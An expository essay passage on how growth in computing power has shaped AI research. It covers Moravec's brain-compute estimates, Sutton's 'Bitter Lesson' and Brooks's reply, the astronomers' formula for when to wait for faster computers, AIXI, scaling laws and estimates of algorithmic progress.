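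Both of Helix's networks run inside the robot, under the same power limit that Brooks faced. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a 2025 computer for robots, draws up to 130 watts. By Connell's rule, that suits a robot of 130 pounds, about the weight of a person. The Thor is rated at around 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so robots can now do vastly more computing within nearly the same power limit.

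### Which judgements held

Moravec was right that real-time vision was far beyond a 1-MIPS computer, and his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for coarse three-dimensional mapping was about right. His longer-term forecast relied too much on computer speed. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he suggested that by about 2010 a robot with 5,000 MIPS could be programmed for almost any simple chore. Such robots were still uncommon by then, even though many computers were that fast. Developers still lacked training data and good methods for training robots on it.

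Brooks's doubts about learning now look mistaken. In 1991 he called backpropagation inconvenient for robots because it was slow and needed tuning by hand, and he did not list ALVINN among the exceptions. The same year, Pomerleau described how ALVINN had learned to drive in five minutes. Brooks also did not believe that computer vision would ever produce the models that planners needed. Driverless cars now track the vehicles and people around them well enough to plan a route between them, although their models are still far from complete.

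Brooks was more cautious about his own method. He listed two unsolved problems, getting more than a dozen behaviours to work together and automating their construction. Researchers never solved these problems with hand-built layers on the scale he hoped for, and developers now mostly train such behaviours instead.

Other parts of Brooks's critique have lasted. ALVINN and its successors turn images into actions without first building a symbolic description, as he said was possible. Helix's fast network keeps correcting the hands without waiting for the slower network, much as Genghis's legs reacted without waiting for a plan. But Brooks had dismissed hybrids that put a reasoning system on top of a reactive system, and Helix is close to being such a hybrid.

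His warning about simulation needs more qualification. He thought simulated sensors let researchers avoid the hard problems, and ALVINN's trouble with real bends supported his view. Faster computers have since made it practical to train a controller in simulations varied so widely that it often works on a real robot. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk on uneven ground in about 20 minutes by simulating thousands of copies of it on one GPU.

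## Should researchers design for computers that do not yet exist?

Brooks designed his first robots around the small processors they could carry. Thirty years later, robots carried computers many thousands of times as fast. A researcher who expects such growth could plan for the later computers instead, and people have proposed several ways to do this. Moravec held that computer power sets the pace of AI. Alan Kay, who worked at Xerox in the 1970s, paid extra for a kind of computer that would later be cheap. Richard Sutton advises researchers to choose methods that keep improving as computing grows, and Marcus Hutter began by asking what a program should do if computing were unlimited. A group of astronomers calculated when it is best to wait for faster computers. A researcher can accept any of these ideas without accepting the others.

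### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. His best evidence came from computer vision, where one MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that picked objects out of a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so he expected them to need about 10,000 MIPS to be quick enough for practical use.

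He also noticed that the best method changed with the size of the computer. Carefully hand-written programs did best at 1 MIPS. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh too many possibilities for anyone to set all its parameters by hand, so programs that learned their parameters did better. For example, the first good programs for reading printed text ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Trainable programs replaced them above 100 MIPS.

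Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the human retina. He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the 2020s. His earlier estimates, which he listed in 2004, were lower. Anders Sandberg suggested a much higher one in the commentary on the 1998 article.

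| Basis of the estimate | Source | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Switching operations in the brain | Moravec, 1970s | 1 million |
| Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | Moravec, mid-1980s | 10 million |
| Retina, scaled up by volume | Moravec, 1990s | 100 million |
| Signals between groups of neurons in the cortex | Sandberg, 1998 | 10 billion |

Moravec's calculation from volume seems to contain a mistake. He gave the retina's area as less than a square centimetre, but it is about 11 square centimetres. With the larger area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 million MIPS.

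Moravec's check against chess is weak too. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that share of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that share. Later programs also reached Kasparov's level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power, so Deep Blue's speed reflects the chess programs of 1997 more than it reflects Kasparov's brain.

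Errors of this size matter less if computers keep improving quickly. If speed doubles every year, as Moravec assumed, computers become ten times faster in a little over three years and cover the whole range in the table in about thirteen. A more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only the computing needed to run a finished program, which researchers still have to find.

### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

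In the 1998 commentary, Hanson asked whether the speed of AI progress is supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any AI researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec's record of typical machines is the wrong evidence, and some researchers had Connection Machines before 1990.

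Moravec replied that hardly anyone in AI had effective access to such power. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have given each of them 100 times as much, putting them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, this would still be progress, since a tenth of the money for a hundredth of the researchers would give each researcher ten times as much.

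Moravec then built a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a basic computer with full support each cost $100,000 a year, that the computer runs at 100 MIPS in the first year and doubles in speed every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. He then divided the same hardware budget among different numbers of people. The last column shows the number of researchers multiplied by the years available.

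| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Year with enough computing | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × basic | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 × basic | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 × basic | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 × basic | 14 | 140 |

Concentrating the computers saves at most six years and gives up more than 99% of the researchers' time. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, because many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This answer is sensible, but it weakens his original claim, because if the number of people trying things also matters, computer power is one of at least two things that set the pace. Hanson said that a proper model would need to state how many trials the job takes, what each one costs and how the rate of success depends on both people and computers, but neither he nor Moravec had those numbers.

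Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they saw that those fields needed too much computing. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with those. Moravec answered that researchers such as McCarthy had copied only the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most human competence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

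Hanson asked whether faster computers would help anyone gather those terabytes. Moravec replied only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and that computing was the main one for the time being. Language models have since supported Moravec's side, because they acquire most of their knowledge through computation. Hanson was still partly right, since people had to write the text these models learn from.

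### Buying a future computer early

At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), Kay led a group that wanted to design software for small personal computers, but in 1972 none existed. Kay had about $230,000 for ordinary minicomputers, and his colleagues Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker proposed using the money to build a new machine instead. That machine, the Alto, first ran in 1973. It cost more than $10,000 to build, had 128 kilobytes of memory and a screen that could show any pattern of dots, and served one person at a time.

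Kay reasoned that a research group should work out what will be cheap in ten or fifteen years and pay whatever it costs to have it now. His group used the Alto to develop Smalltalk, a programming language with overlapping windows on the screen. When Apple's Macintosh went on sale in 1984, people at PARC had been using and correcting that kind of software for a decade. The Macintosh had 128 kilobytes of memory, like the Alto, and sold for $2,495, about a tenth of what the Alto had cost, allowing for inflation.

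This practice works when money can cover the gap between present and future computers. Xerox had to cover a factor of about ten. In Moravec's model of 1998, human-level AI was a factor of a million away. In 1974 he had suggested a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, which he thought could connect a million microprocessors within ten years for a few billion dollars. Researchers would have developed the machine's programs on it as it grew, much as Kay's group used the Alto. By the end of the 1970s it was clear to Moravec that nobody would pay for this.

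In 1998 another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody spent twenty million dollars on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec replied that it would cost hundreds of millions. He wrote that computer power grows only in proportion to the money spent but multiplies over time, so he was content to keep working patiently towards AI around 2020.

### When is it worth waiting?

When computers are improving quickly, a long calculation may finish sooner if researchers wait for a faster machine before starting it. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when this is true. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

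Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today, and speed for a given price doubles every 18 months. A team that waits s months and then buys a computer finishes after

total time = s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

For a job of ten years, or 120 months, the formula gives these results:

| Wait (years) | Speed of the new computer | Running time (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
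| 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 40.3 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

The best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, where ln is the natural logarithm and 26 is 18 divided by ln 2. For a 120-month job, this gives a wait of 39.7 months, or 3.3 years, followed by a run of 26 months. A month of waiting shortens the run by about 3.9%, which saves more than a month only if the run is longer than 26 months. Any shorter job finishes earliest if the team starts at once.

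The result assumes that the team buys one computer and keeps it. If the team could move its unfinished calculation to the newest machine at any moment, it would finish the ten-year job in about 3.7 years by starting immediately. Researchers who rent computing time can do nearly this.

Whether to wait for a faster computer also depends on how quickly speed doubles. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), the easy gains from buying a new computer every two years began to run out around 2000. The threshold for waiting is the doubling time divided by 0.69, so if speed doubled only every five years, any job of less than about seven years would be worth starting at once.

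AI research differs from the astronomers' problem in a more basic way, because nobody has the program yet. Suppose finding it takes 100 trials, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each trial takes a month of thinking and programming, plus a month of computing at today's speed, and the team always uses a current computer. If the team starts now, it finishes after about 9.8 years. The computing alone would take 100 months at today's speed, for which the astronomers' formula gives a wait of 35 months. If the team waits that long before starting, it finishes about 11.7 years from now. Faster computers shorten the computing but not the thinking and programming, which the team has delayed by almost three years.

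A team looking for a program also doesn't know N, the amount of computing required. A better idea can reduce N by far more than a few years of hardware progress, as pruning did in chess, and people find such ideas by working on the problem. Researchers hired all at once would get in each other's way, because a million people cannot do in a day a series of experiments that build on each other. Hanson drew the extreme conclusion that, if they didn't, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

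Moravec thought the number of trials would be manageable. He estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence with at most 10^18 lives, including all the failures, and that engineers had already repeated much of its work. But if testing each design took one second on a computer as powerful as his estimate for the brain, 10^18 tests would take about 30 billion years. The search could be far shorter, because most of those lives belonged to animals with much smaller brains and engineers can search more efficiently than evolution, but nobody knew how much shorter.

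### Unlimited computing and different hardware

Hutter, a German computer scientist, put aside the limits of hardware altogether. In 2000 he described AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that acts in an unknown world and receives rewards. It treats the world as an unknown computer program and considers every program that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far. A shorter program counts for more. For each possible rule p for choosing actions, AIXI adds up

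score of p = sum over all matching programs q of 2^(−length of q in bits) × the total reward that p would earn if q were the world.

AIXI then follows the rule with the highest score. For example, suppose only two programs match the agent's past, one of 10 bits and one of 13. AIXI gives the shorter one 2^3 = 8 times as much weight. Action A earns a reward of 1 only if the shorter program is right, and action B earns 5 only if the longer one is right. The scores are in the ratio 8 to 5, so AIXI chooses A. If B could earn 9, AIXI would choose B.

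No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which ones. Hutter also defined a version that limits the length and running time of the programs, but each extra bit of length doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast could handle programs only one bit longer in the same time. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer of 100 million MIPS would need 400 million years to execute one instruction of each.

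AIXI is useful because it separates the question of what an intelligent agent should compute from the question of how to compute it efficiently, but it is useless as a design to keep ready for a larger computer. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a rough approximation, which learned noughts and crosses, a very simple kind of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. To make it run, they considered only a restricted family of predictors and sampled possible futures instead of examining them all, and these shortcuts took as much thought as any design for a small computer.

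In 2002, Yudkowsky instead started from existing hardware. A human neuron can send about 200 signals a second, so anything a person does within a second takes fewer than 200 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. For example, it might find a relevant memory by comparing the present scene with every stored memory simultaneously.

A 2-gigahertz computer of 2002 would need about 14 hours to recall one memory if it imitated the brain with one operation for each of the brain's 10^14 connections. But it could perform billions of steps in sequence, which a brain cannot. Yudkowsky therefore suggested asking what the recall process would look like if it had evolved on computer chips. A program could calculate a short code for each memory, chosen so that similar memories usually get the same code, and then search only the memories with a matching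 code. He warned that such a program might miss connections that are obvious to a person. In 1998, Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani had published a method of this kind for finding similar items, and later versions search collections of billions of items.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky made fun of people who blame AI's failures on slow computers. He imagined researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build "Artificial Addition" by entering facts such as 21 + 16 = 37. A full table of sums for numbers of 32 binary digits would have 2^64 entries, about 18 billion billion. Optimists in this imaginary field blame past failures on a lack of computing power. A big enough computer could hold the table, but a simple circuit can add two such numbers digit by digit in 32 steps.

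Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and did not prove that real AI researchers were making this mistake. But some were. Before Bayesian networks, researchers who rejected probability because of its enormous tables were in much the same position.

### McCarthy on fast enough computers

McCarthy applied this reasoning to intelligence as a whole. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a guide for general readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier, PDP-10s of about 1 MIPS, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive because the missing ideas were fundamental, whereas Moravec estimated the date from a chart of computer prices.

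McCarthy argued that if people do a task better than computers, or if computers need a great deal of computation to match them, then the programmers do not know the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. His example in 2007 was Go, which programs played very badly. As with chess, he blamed the programs' inability to divide a position into parts. He called this a "scandalous weakness" and expected research to overcome it eventually.

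In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, using neural networks, games against itself and a great deal of search. By McCarthy's test, its programmers still lacked understanding, and that judgment would have been reasonable, since they could not write down what the networks had learned. But they built a program that played Go without first finding the theory he was waiting for.

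McCarthy's claim about old computers is hard to refute because it concerns a program that nobody has written. Chess gives it some support, since a 2016 program could apparently have played at champion level on a mid-1990s computer. Memory limits count against it. McCarthy considered common-sense knowledge essential, and Cyc contained a million hand-written statements in 1995 without having nearly enough. At 20 bytes each, they would fill about 20 megabytes, and a PDP-10 program could address little more than one. A disk could have held them, but a program that had to read from a 1977 disk for every trivial fact would have run very slowly.

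Even if a small program of this kind is possible, a small computer may not be enough to find it. The developers of Stockfish needed huge numbers of test games to find methods that an old machine could have run. McCarthy's advice to look for better mechanisms was reasonable, but finding them may require the large computers he thought unnecessary.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known advice to plan for larger computers is a short essay by Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claimed that general methods that make use of computation are in the end the most effective, "and by a large margin". He gave four observations:

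1. AI researchers have often tried to build their knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying for the researcher.
3. In the long run, progress stops, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton wrote that most researchers work as if the amount of computing were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But far more computing becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. In principle, a researcher could both add knowledge and develop methods that use more computing. In practice, time spent on one is not available for the other, people become attached to the approach they chose, and hand-written knowledge complicates a program in ways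 that make extra computing harder to use. He therefore wanted researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

Unlike Moravec's forecast, Sutton's lesson tells a researcher what to do today, without waiting or estimating the brain's computing power. But whether to follow it depends on the researcher's time horizon. If speed doubles every 18 months, computing grows fourfold during a three-year doctorate and a thousandfold in fifteen years. A student with three years, or a company that has to sell a product next year, may do better with hand-written knowledge, which Sutton agrees helps in the short term. Lenat, who planned Cyc to run for decades, had much more reason to follow Sutton's advice.

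Sutton's essay also simplifies the history. Sutton wrote that the statistical speech systems of the 1970s won while doing much more computation. But Harpy, the winner of DARPA's programme, used a third as much computation as Hearsay-II, and people had written its grammar and pronunciations. Deep Blue relied on a hand-made evaluation function as well as speed. Both examples still support the claim that methods based on search and learning gained more as computers improved.

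The lesson is harder to follow in advance. "Search and learning" covers many methods, most of which do not keep improving as computers get faster. For example, vanishing gradients kept deep networks from gaining much from faster computers, and a researcher in 1991 who simply trusted learning and Moore's law would have been stuck. Somebody had to find out why the method stopped improving and change it. The lesson is sound as advice to do that work, but it does not support the idea that extra computing makes such work unnecessary.

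### Brooks's answer

Brooks replied within about a week. His central objection, in *A Better Lesson*, is that successful learning systems still need a great deal of human design, which has only moved elsewhere. People design the network, choose how to train it, and collect and label the examples. Convolutional networks recognise an object anywhere in a picture because their designers built that ability in. Making a network learn it from examples would take many times as much training.

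Sutton had listed convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested image recognition without it, using a Transformer that has very little built-in knowledge of how images are arranged. With about 1.3 million training images, it did worse than good convolutional networks, so convolution was still the better choice at that scale. With 300 million, it did slightly better. Sutton was right that methods with less built-in knowledge would eventually do better, though they needed far more data, as Brooks had argued.

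Brooks also thought the networks lacked some useful knowledge. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but a network receives only the colours that the camera records. He mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People would not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Researchers had placed the tape specifically to mislead that network, which weakens the example, but it still shows that the network was relying on something other than what a driver would look at.

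He also objected that some networks needed so much computing that only very large companies could train them, which he did not consider a sustainable way to make progress. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain uses 20. Some computer architects told him that the doubling time for a single chip was moving from one year towards twenty. By the astronomers' formula, a twenty-year doubling time would make it pointless to wait for a better chip for any job shorter than 29 years. He wrote that special chips for neural networks could help, but engineers would have to design them for particular kinds of network and redesign them for new problems.

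Sutton's argument depends on computing getting cheaper, as he said in his first paragraph. Brooks proposes instead to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and human ingenuity. That is a good rule for choosing a method today, but it does little to answer Sutton's question of which method will be cheapest in fifteen years.

A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a more useful compromise, building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. The assumption that a cat is still a cat on the left side of the picture meets this standard, while a hand-written list of everything that makes an animal a cat probably doesn't. The commenter added that it is not at all obvious how to find such knowledge in general.

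### Human knowledge in the training text

Language models look like the strongest case for Sutton's lesson. Nobody wrote grammar rules or facts into them, and they improved greatly with more computing. In September 2025, the economist Brad DeLong wrote in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that they had proved the lesson much truer than Sutton would have dared to imagine, at least for problems that resemble search and learning. He wanted to know where that class of problems ends.

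Sutton himself was less sure. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on 26 September 2025, he called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would run out of text, and whether systems that get their data from experience would then overtake them.

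Anna Rogers (2026) developed this doubt in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (large language models), asking whose knowledge the lesson is about. Sutton's essay concerns the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and does not cover that of the millions of people who wrote the training text. If their knowledge counts too, larger models depend on human knowledge more than earlier programs did.

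Rogers blamed the confusion on Sutton's examples from chess and Go. A program can produce unlimited games by playing against itself, and the rules always determine who has won. Text is different, because somebody has to write it, and its quality depends on the writer's reasons for writing. In the essay, which the machine learning conference ICLR published on its blog, Rogers added that developers now select training text to raise scores on particular tests. To her, this looks like the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples replace each rule.

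The comparison with hand-written rules goes a little too far. A model can use a sentence without anyone deciding in advance what the sentence is good for, so extra computing did replace the kind of labour that made Cyc expensive. But Rogers is right that no amount of computing can give a model information about what happened last week or how people in a small community speak unless someone records it.

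Researchers probably shouldn't want to do without human text, either. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask accepted Sutton's point that babies and animals do not learn mainly by imitation, but objected that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation. A program that learned everything from its own experience would have to repeat much of what evolution and human culture have already done. If Moravec's figure of 10^18 lives is right, that could take a very long time to compute.

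Rogers did not expect text generated by other models to remove the dependence on people. Such text can teach a model the form of a good summary, she argued, but it cannot supply the facts. This matters less where software can check answers, as in mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model had become much better at both by attempting problems and receiving a reward for each correct answer, without human-written solutions to imitate. The model had first learned from an enormous amount of human text, so DeepSeek's researchers had benefited from the savings that Trask describes before turning to the kind of learning that Sutton prefers.

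## What later growth in computing shows about the earlier judgements

The large computers that Moravec expected now exist, and researchers have published how much arithmetic it took to train the best-known neural networks. We can use these figures to calculate how far such networks were beyond the capacity of 1990s computers.

### Modern networks on the computers of the 1990s

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 photograph contest, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reaches this figure in two ways. The first counts operations:

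1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3

The formula includes a factor of 2 because multiplications and additions are counted separately, and a factor of 3 because backpropagation adds about twice the work of running the network forwards. The second method multiplies the top speed of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards by the five and a half days they ran and by the third of their capacity assumed to have done useful work. The two results differ by less than 10%.

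Training a language model takes approximately 6 × the number of weights × the number of word fragments in the training text, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives 175 billion weights and 300 billion fragments, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Two computers show the range of speeds available in the 1990s. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, measured 9.3 million FLOP per second on a Sun Sparc 10, the type of workstation on which LeCun's group timed its digit readers. ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US Department of Energy, was the fastest computer in the world in June 1997. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, it solved equations at 1.068 trillion FLOP per second. The table rounds these speeds to 10^7 and 10^12.

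| Network | Training FLOP | Sparc 10 | ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 7 × 10^10 | 2 hours | less than 0.1 seconds |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 1,600 years | 6 days |
| Smallest model in the GPT-3 paper, 2020 | 2.3 × 10^20 | 700,000 years | 7 years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1 billion years | 10,000 years |

A vision researcher with a Sparc 10 who thought a network like AlexNet was infeasible was right. By this count, ASCI Red, the fastest machine of 1997, could have trained it. Krizhevsky's two $500 cards did about 10^12 useful operations per second, which gave him roughly as much computing power in 2012 as ASCI Red. But the Department of Energy had bought ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons, as part of a five-year programme that cost $900 million, and was unlikely to lend it to researchers who wanted to classify photographs.

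### Speed, memory, data and repeated trials

Six days is also too optimistic, because programs seldom run at a computer's full speed. *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Henry, Fay and colleagues, 1998) gives an example from ASCI Red. Each of its processors could do 200 million FLOP per second, but only if it didn't have to wait for the numbers it needed. Multiplying two long lists of numbers, item by item, means moving four numbers to or from main memory for each multiplication. This takes at least 12 processor cycles, which limits the speed to about 16 million FLOP per second. A simple program reached 4 or 5 million.

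Multiplying large tables of numbers is much more efficient, because the processor can use each number many times before it fetches another. A pair of processors reached 345 million FLOP per second out of a possible 400 million on this task, while the main routine of a program for simulating shock waves ran at only about 17 million per processor. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying such tables, so it suits these machines better than most scientific programs do.

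Dividing the work among processors would have been harder. AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 photographs, while ASCI Red had more than 4,500 nodes with two processors each. Most nodes would have had nothing to do unless programmers split the calculation for each photograph across several nodes, which would then have had to exchange intermediate results constantly. Even from 2012 to 2014, according to *AI and compute*, few researchers had the software to train on many graphics chips, and most of the results it covers from those years used one to eight. Methods for training on much larger batches of examples came a few years later.

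OpenAI's analysts typically assumed that ordinary processors do useful work at 17% of their top speed. Training AlexNet on the full ASCI Red would have taken about 18 days at that rate, and about five weeks at the speed of the shock-wave routine. Small machines lost speed similarly. LeCun's Sun-4/260 did about 250,000 FLOP per second while training his digit reader, less than a quarter of what Dongarra measured on the same model of computer.

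ASCI Red had too little memory to train GPT-3, even if someone had been willing to wait. Mattson and Henry, in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, put its memory at 594 gigabytes. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, to hold the weight, its latest gradient and some running averages. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would therefore need 2.8 terabytes, more than the machine's memory and its two one-terabyte disk systems combined. AlexNet would have fitted, and so would its training photographs, which take up about 240 gigabytes at the reduced size Krizhevsky used.

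However, the labelled collection of photographs did not yet exist, and neither did GPT-3's training text, which was about 2,000 times as long as the 100 million words IBM's speech group had gathered. No one gets a network right at the first attempt, either, and twenty trials of 18 days each would have occupied the world's fastest computer for about a year. The shock-wave program had run for about 150 hours on fewer than half of that computer's nodes, but its few runs on all of them were shorter because other users were waiting.

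Researchers eventually got far more computing power by spending more money and using more chips, as well as faster ones. OpenAI estimates that the computing used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. The earlier trend does not show Moravec's thirty years without growth in computing power, but it may not contradict him. The figures for old systems may be wrong by a factor of ten, and researchers can use more computing in training by running a program for longer on the same computer.

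### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, the amount of training text and the computing used to train it. A formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. A model that always gave equal probability to N fragments, one of them correct, and none to any others would have a loss of ln N.

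Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers and found that they followed

loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−0.093).

C is the training compute in FLOP and k is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. At 10^15 FLOP the loss was about 5.3, so the removable part was 3.4. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81. Extending the curve gives these values, although the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP:

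| Training FLOP | Removable part | Loss | Like choosing between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.40 | 5.30 | 200 fragments |
| 10^17 | 2.22 | 4.12 | 61 |
| 10^19 | 1.44 | 3.34 | 28 |
| 10^21 | 0.94 | 2.84 | 17 |
| 10^23 | 0.61 | 2.51 | 12 |

Halving the removable part takes about 1,700 times as much compute. In this sense Papert had a point when he wrote in 1988 that neural networks scale very badly. A researcher who doubled the training time would have reduced the removable part by only 6%, and could easily have concluded that the method was near its limit. Nobody could see from small experiments that the improvement would continue at the same slow rate as compute grew by many more factors of ten, or that companies would pay for that compute. GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had eight years earlier.

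Kaplan's group also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger networks and relatively little for more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice, finding that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. By one of their estimates, a network of GPT-3's size should be trained on 4.3 trillion fragments of text, 14 times as many as OpenAI used. Interpolating between their figures suggests that OpenAI would have done better to use the same compute to train a network of about 46 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion fragments.

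Gundlach and colleagues report that researchers have since traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small networks in his experiments. Researchers have also found that the exponent depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into fragments. Hoffmann's group had measured an exponent of 0.154 instead of 0.093. With the higher exponent, halving the removable part takes only about 90 times as much compute.

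Developers no longer follow Hoffmann's recipe closely either. They train smaller networks on far more text than it recommends, because smaller networks are cheaper to run for millions of users. They also spend much more on reinforcement learning after the model has learned from text. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI based o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one earlier model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvements from this later training. A scaling law for text prediction does not cover those gains or predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

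### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Better methods can achieve the same result with less computing. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

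Training a network to AlexNet's level with the methods of 2019 would take about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. The Sparc 10 would take 36 years instead of 1,600. A good desktop computer of 1997, at 10^8 FLOP per second, would take three to four years, and ten of them could in theory finish in under five months. A well-funded laboratory in 1997 might therefore have managed it if it had had the 2019 methods and the ImageNet photographs. Without the 2019 methods, it would have needed 440 such desktops to finish in the same time.

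Hernandez and Brown also quote an earlier survey by Katja Grace, who compared progress from software and hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She concluded that better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She warned that this estimate was probably optimistic for software in general, since people tend to measure progress where it is fast.

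For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, falling 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, with halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. These three estimates are close, but when Ho reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he found that, with their margins of error, they range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction in compute a year. His own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also reported Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of what Ho's own paper found.

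Most of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute cannot explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual assumption as

capability = A × T,

where T is the training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, every developer gains equally, whether they have one workstation or a hundred thousand chips. Gundlach and his colleagues tested whether this is true.

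### Gundlach's experiments

The team began with a small Transformer that used current techniques and replaced them one at a time with older ones, such as an earlier rule for adjusting the weights or an earlier way of encoding word order. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes individually saved less than half of the compute. All the improvements together, including the move to the Transformer from a network of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

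Published estimates for three techniques that the team did not test add factors of about 2, 3 and 1.6, bringing the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

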